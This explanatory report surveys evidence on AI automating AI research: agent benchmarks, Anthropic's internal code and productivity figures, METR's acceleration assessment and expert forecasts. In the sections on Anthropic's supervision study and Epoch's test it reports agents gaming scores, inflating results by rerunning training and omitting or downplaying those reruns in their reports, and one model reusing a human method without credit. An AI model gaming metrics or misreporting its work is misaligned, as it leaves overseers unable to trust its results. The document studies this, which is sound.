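Agents do less well when they have to handle more of the process. In PostTrainBench, they get a small model that has only been pretrained and a fixed amount of time to make it better at answering questions. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports that the best score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. The developers' own release versions of the models averaged about 51%.

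### Supervising a stronger model

Anthropic has published some of the strongest results on tasks with automatic scores. In an April 2026 study, agents worked on how a small, weak model can supervise a larger, stronger one, a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the stronger model learns from those labels. The ceiling is the stronger model's performance when trained on correct labels. A method's score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and this ceiling that it closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 75% closes three-quarters of the gap.

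Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and closed 97% of it, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers gave each copy a different rough idea to start from, and the copies shared their findings.

The gains shrank outside the original task. On new data, the agents' best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose that answer, which bypassed the weak teacher.

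Anthropic followed with a second study in August, which The Indian Express covered in *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. They improved a model's results on all ten benchmarks of misaligned behavior without making the model worse overall. On average, the best agent method overtook the proposals of experienced human researchers within six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Still, the agents' work is only as good as the benchmarks, and someone has to build benchmarks that capture the behavior people want.

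### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI set a harder task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to come up with something comparable to Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access, and had to find an idea, implement it, analyze the results, and decide whether to continue.

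On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, apparently by copying older methods it already knew. But Sol's version made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding gains that fell outside the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no useful discovery. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. If that limit applied in Epoch's test, the 2% may understate what the underlying model could do.

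Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. The best of ten tries of a useless method will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its own reruns out of its report. A lab using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time it had saved.

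Two newer models did better, though they probably already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing the human method, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the original result. Part of the agents' difficulty was therefore in carrying out a good idea, even when they already had one.

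### Open questions judged by experts

Many research questions have no score for an agent to improve. One way to test agents on them is to send AI-written papers to conference reviewers who don't know which papers AI wrote. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also cheaply generate and submit many papers, then report only the one that gets in.

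Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions, which were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. An author of each submission, who had spent months on the same question, graded the result.

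The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The graders also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

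The agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them quickly when difficulties arose. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. The grader compared this argument to a "proof by example."

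The agents also had an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no case in which an agent misrepresented its data to make its paper look better, whereas both of Epoch's agents inflated their results. This may be because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a metric, while Kirgis's agents had to satisfy a reviewer and could finish by honestly reporting a negative result.

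The evaluation also has weaknesses. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. No human team tried the same questions in six days, so the agents' work is compared with months of human work. More time might not have helped the agents much, since the graders objected mainly to their choice of experiments and their reasoning.

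To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. That agent did clearly better at finding data, locating a real-world dataset. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It made no new contribution either.

### Programmers with and without AI

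AI can speed up research even when it can't do a whole project, and randomized trials can measure how much it helps. METR ran the best-known trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

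The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. With AI, they spent less time writing code but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The setting favored the humans, because the developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew things that no model could easily find in the code.

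The exact size of the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between what people believed and what was measured matters more, because much of the evidence from inside the labs comes from surveys of their own staff.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore lost many of the cases where AI was likely to help most, and a fair comparison group gets harder to find as people depend more on AI. Developers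 who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

### Searching and judging

Agents did best where each attempt took few resources and its result was hard to dispute, because they could then make up for poor judgment by making many attempts. About 97% of the changes that Karpathy's agent tried failed, and it still made progress. When an experiment on an open question fails, a researcher has to judge whether the idea or the experiment was bad. The agents in the shadow evaluations usually concluded that the idea was bad.

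Epoch's test complicates this contrast, because its agents had a score and still failed. But each attempt was expensive, the scores were noisy, and small changes to known methods did not produce anything as good as the human invention. Having a score may therefore matter less than being able to reach a good result in small steps and check each one. The human comparison also matters, since Anthropic's agents competed with a week of work on existing methods and Epoch's with a new method good enough to publish.

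If AI could judge research reliably, labs could train agents on its verdicts, much as they already train them on mathematics and code. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations rejected every draft, but every draft deserved rejection, so the evaluations don't show whether it would have recognized a good paper.

How much this weakness would hold back recursive self-improvement depends on where AI progress comes from. If it comes mostly from small gains, as Ball and Anthropic describe, agents that are only good at searching could greatly speed it up. If it depends on occasional inventions like Muon, people will remain the bottleneck for longer. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development is open-ended. Benchmarks don't settle this question either, because they may not reflect how labs actually automate their work, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn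 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

The samples are very small. The shadow evaluations covered two questions in five runs, including two pilots, and Epoch's test used one invention. An agent that could succeed on 30% of projects like these would still fail two out of two about half the time. The similar mistakes across runs, and with a second model, are better evidence of a real weakness than the two rejections alone. Reports of AI contributing to research are biased in the other direction, because they favor successes (METR, 2026). METR also notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work.

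The results also go out of date quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues published in August, they were already planning to test stronger models, and in a later essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they said they would repeat the evaluations regularly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. The newest evidence is less direct because it comes from tasks that did not specifically test AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

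Researchers also cannot simply rerun an old test on each new model. The newer models Epoch tested had probably been trained on the paper they were supposed to match. A fair test of invention therefore needs unpublished research, as well as experts willing to spend days grading the result.

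## Measurements from inside the frontier labs

Outside experiments can measure how well an agent does a task that a researcher picked, but measuring how much agents contribute to the next model requires a lab's own records of its code, its training runs and the scores of its unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic published some of these records and let METR examine many more.

### What Anthropic counts

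Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because automatic tools, not people, produced some of the other lines. But the figure only measures who wrote the code, so it could reach 100% without the lab moving any faster if engineers spent as long specifying and checking Claude's code as they once spent writing their own.

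Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the company did not gain four years of progress.

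Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude leads 26% of model research and development. Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to rate AI's part in the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work in August was at level 4, where Claude leads and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, which includes work that AI does in large part under close human direction. None was at level 5, full autonomy.

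The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may make a gradual change look explosive, because the figure counts only work above a threshold. If Claude slowly came to need less direction on many similar tasks, a large share of them could move from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The ratings are also uncertain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

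Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the lab is moving. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if supervising Claude takes a lot of time.

Anthropic's June essay also describes tests that come closer to measuring research skill. Each new model gets the same code for training a small AI model and has to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gains depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not carry over to real training runs.

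Anthropic also tested the models' judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unproductive direction. Claude models read the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could catch some human mistakes, but a lab that always followed their advice would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

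### From lines of code to research speed

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate part of Anthropic's progress multiplier from the eightfold rise in code. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. In Cobb-Douglas, the simplest standard economic model of production, multiplying the amount of code they produce by some factor multiplies their total output by that factor raised to the power of one half. Eight times as much code therefore gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research per person, even if AI helps only with code.

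The model assumes that coding and other research work can substitute for each other to a moderate degree. Kwa found that changing this assumption makes surprisingly little difference. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, it soon loses its value and researchers put their time elsewhere. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster per hour, and they would then spend 17% of their time on it. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend 95% of their time coding, and a speed-up of about four times per hour is enough to produce the same increase. Research per person rises 2.75-fold with poor substitution and 3.07-fold with good substitution. These estimates are close partly because researchers decide how much code to write, so the amount reflects both how easy code has become to produce and how useful it is. Luck also plays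 a part, since the two effects cancel out when code output grows about 7.4-fold.

The quality of the code matters much more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing by Kwa's rough central estimate, 1.83, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Researchers may also produce code of little value because it takes almost no effort or because they enjoy it. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

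A lab's progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the lab's overall research speed is proportional to the speed-up of its researchers raised to the power 0.55. Combining this rule with the Cobb-Douglas formula gives very different results for the same eightfold rise in lines of code:

| Growth in useful code | Share of time once spent coding | Speed-up per researcher | Speed-up of the whole lab |
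|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 75% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4.4-fold | 50% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4.4-fold | 25% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 25% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Kwa thinks the bottom of this range is unlikely and puts the speed-up per researcher at around 2.5, which would make the whole lab about 1.7 times faster. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and the newer models did not seem much wordier, so verbosity probably explains little of it. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, research per person would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

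The same rule helps explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In April, the company estimated that AI's effect fell well short of doubling its overall pace. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. Kwa does not find this reassuring, because labs are also adding compute. If compute grew eightfold while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would run about five times faster, although AI's help would account for only a factor of two.

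### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could measure progress more directly because Anthropic gave it the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on November 5, after work that ran from August 12 to October 29. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in his newsletter, thezvi. METR's staff saw records of training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits.

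METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

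METR's own range was wider, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores. METR also had to consider whether the index measures the right kind of progress and whether the earlier period is a fair comparison.

The unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these, called only Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and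 otherwise continued at its old pace.

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR, which had Anthropic's records of training compute, was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute had been growing all along, but steady growth was already contributing to progress in the earlier period, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

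That made the result harder to explain. METR had reasoned beforehand that, because of diminishing returns and the importance of compute, a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. AI labor is the natural candidate, since Anthropic's use of it had grown enormously. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October but, according to Infobae, called the number very uncertain.

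METR's attribution of Anthropic's progress to AI is uncertain because nobody can observe how the company would have done over the same year without AI. The finding about compute concerns training, but more compute for experiments could also have sped up research, as could better researchers or a lucky discovery. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. When Mythos Preview came out well above the earlier trend, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It shared further details only with outside reviewers. METR's attribution to AI therefore applies mainly to the later part of the year, for which the record is shortest.

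The 80% figure also implies a progress multiplier of about 1.7. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without that contribution it would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The true multiplier may be a little higher, because Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period. The 1.7 estimate is close to Kwa's, which came from different data, but both have such wide margins of error that the agreement is only weak support.

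#### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and let it remove anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on redacted evidence.

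Outsiders can read that METR found no major bottleneck, but they cannot examine most of the analysis behind that finding. They also cannot see the evidence for the 80% or METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Other experts might have reached different conclusions from the same material. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about the conclusions. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

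Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other labs how to go faster. The second reason is stronger if METR is right, since a method that doubled one lab's pace could do the same for its rivals. But the same argument would justify more secrecy as progress speeds up, which is when outsiders most need to know about it.

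There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It takes no payment from the labs, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic, however, was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have benefited from appearing to make fast progress. If it releases the models in question, outsiders can at least run benchmarks on them to check the scores.

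### How well the doubling holds up

METR's factor of two may overestimate the acceleration if the earlier period was unusually slow, a possibility METR acknowledges. Epoch AI found that capabilities across the field began to improve faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models arrived partway through METR's earlier period, so the average for that period may combine the slower pace with the faster one that followed.

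Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.5 halfway through the earlier period. The average would be 1.25, and twice the average would be 2.5, which is only about 1.7 times the pace the company had already reached. The acceleration would still be real, but smaller, and well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Benchmarks also favor tasks whose answers a computer can check, and labs can train models on those kinds of tasks. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's analysis, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. If so, part of the recent acceleration may reflect what labs choose to train for.

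METR responds partly by limiting its claim to well-specified tasks. It also points out that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact, so the error could go in either direction. None of this shows that models are getting better twice as fast at open-ended research, where agents did poorly in the shadow evaluations. But building a model takes a great deal of well-specified work, and faster progress on that work could speed up the loop even if judgment lags behind.

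Reports from Anthropic's own staff are the weakest evidence. In March 2026, the median of 130 research employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported an average of about twelve times as much output in informal Slack polls, double the figure reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticized the company's use of a staff survey because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

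Greenblatt's rule gives a way to check the polls against the benchmarks. If every researcher were twelve times as productive, the whole lab should be moving about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. Either the employees overestimate their gains or other bottlenecks hold the lab back more than the rule assumes. METR's factor of two comes mainly from the models' scores, so it does not depend on the polls. The polls matter more for the 80%, since they are part of the evidence that AI could have caused a change of this size.

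It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's pace rose once and has leveled off or is still rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. It found no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. According to McCandlish, METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The next two years would bring four years of progress at the old rate if the pace stayed at twice that rate, and almost nine if it kept doubling every year.

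## What experts expect, and how past forecasts fared

No one can be sure from a lab's records whether the acceleration at Anthropic will continue, so researchers have also asked people who follow AI closely what they expect. Enough time has passed to check some of their answers.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

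Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason was that it would make other dangers arrive sooner. Seventeen also feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt.

The number who expected an intelligence explosion is less clear. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the researchers thought automating AI research could lead to one. Field and colleagues wrote more cautiously that all but two were comfortable discussing an explosion, "or at least speculating" about it, as if it would follow naturally from automation. The two exceptions disliked the term. Sixteen transcripts also include technical doubts about explosive growth. Most of the researchers seem to have considered an explosion possible without being convinced it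 would happen.

Lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and skeptics, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. The shadow evaluations a year later partly supported that expectation, since the agents did all the engineering but chose their experiments badly.

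The lab staff had watched AI improve from the inside, and said their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. An academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot," as one student put it. But people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs have an incentive to impress investors. It is unclear from the interviews how much of the difference in views comes from lab staff having better information and how much from these other factors. Not all senior academics dismiss the idea. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

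Twenty participants gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected labs to keep them internal argued that a lab would not want to speed up its competitors, and that compute used to serve customers is not available for research. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that labs would have to release their models to show investors growing revenue.

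The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and contacts from a training program in AI safety. The 20 out of 25 who held this view therefore can't be used to estimate the share among all AI researchers. In a much larger survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave an "about even chance" that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

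### Odds on a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for numerical forecasts with deadlines. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. METR describes the pilot in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

The main question was about effective compute, which combines the size of training runs and the efficiency of their methods in one number. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

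The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then forecast again, assuming that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing AI reach this level would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups.

The experts' answer is puzzling, because AI that outperforms researchers for a month at a time should make an acceleration more likely. They did think a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Perhaps they thought even excellent month-long projects would leave much of a researcher's job undone. The answer could also be due to chance, since the median of eight people depends on the two in the middle.

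The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas. Superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

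METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before may be closer to the pilot's threshold than it seems. The pilot compared future progress with progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas the Anthropic assessment used a later period, when AI was probably already improving faster. If progress in that period was 1.5 times as fast as in 2018 to 2024, twice that pace would be three times the 2018 to 2024 pace. To meet the threshold, the pace would still have to last two years, and the two studies measured progress differently.

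### A date for AI that outperforms professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

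- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert gave a central date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' central date was 2047.

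These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the median expert should give even odds of agreement by roughly 2057. The question is also about what panelists will say, so an expert who expects colleagues to be slow to recognize AGI should give a later date. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers objected to how it had presented a similarly framed question.

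Neither 2050 nor 2057 is a forecast of when an intelligence explosion would begin, because AI could take over AI research long before it outperforms leading lawyers, doctors and managers. But a strong explosion should bring that wider milestone soon afterwards, so panelists who give a date around 2050 must expect automated AI research to come late, to speed up progress only modestly, or to take a long time to spread to other work. By contrast, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title puts the explosion in 2027.

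How a survey defines full automation can change the forecast by decades. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and analyzed 1,580 responses, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, though both questions describe something close to the end of human labor. Frontier-lab staff were probably underrepresented, because labs now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

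### How earlier forecasts fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the institute's panel, compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

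| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
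| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Year in which AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

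Forecasts about programming went out of date almost as quickly. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding test by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though it did so by solving five problems out of a set of only 15.

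Todd traces many of the early errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores make a test look further from being beaten than it is.

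Other forecasts held up well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none.

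Partway through a forecast period, it is also easier to spot forecasts that were too late or too low than ones that were too early or too high. If a researcher predicts an event for 2054 and it happens in 2026, the error is clear immediately. If another predicts 2030 for an event that will take until 2060, nobody can count that as a miss until 2030. Similarly, the revenue forecast could have proved too low by July, but could not have proved too high before the end of the year. An early count therefore makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more consistently than they may turn out to have done. This doesn't explain the size of the errors in mathematics, or the misses on questions about 2025, which had already come due.

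### Whether to correct forecasts of an explosion

This record is not a clear reason to move every AI forecast earlier, because forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. When Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether people should adjust their views for past mistakes in forecasting AI, a common concern was that the field habitually overpromised. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked AI researchers' predictions from 2016 and judged them "just right" overall.

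Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's index to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview would complete six-hour software tasks 80% of the time. In May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half Todd's estimate. That result still put the panel's end-of-year forecasts within reach, so the panel had underestimated the pace of progress.

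Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are even harder to correct, because they depend on both how soon AI will be able to do AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that labs automate their research by 2030, and a 30% chance that an explosion follows if they do. The combined probability is 12%. If the forecaster doubles the first number to account for past underestimates, the combined probability rises to 24%. Even certainty about automation would raise it only to 30%.

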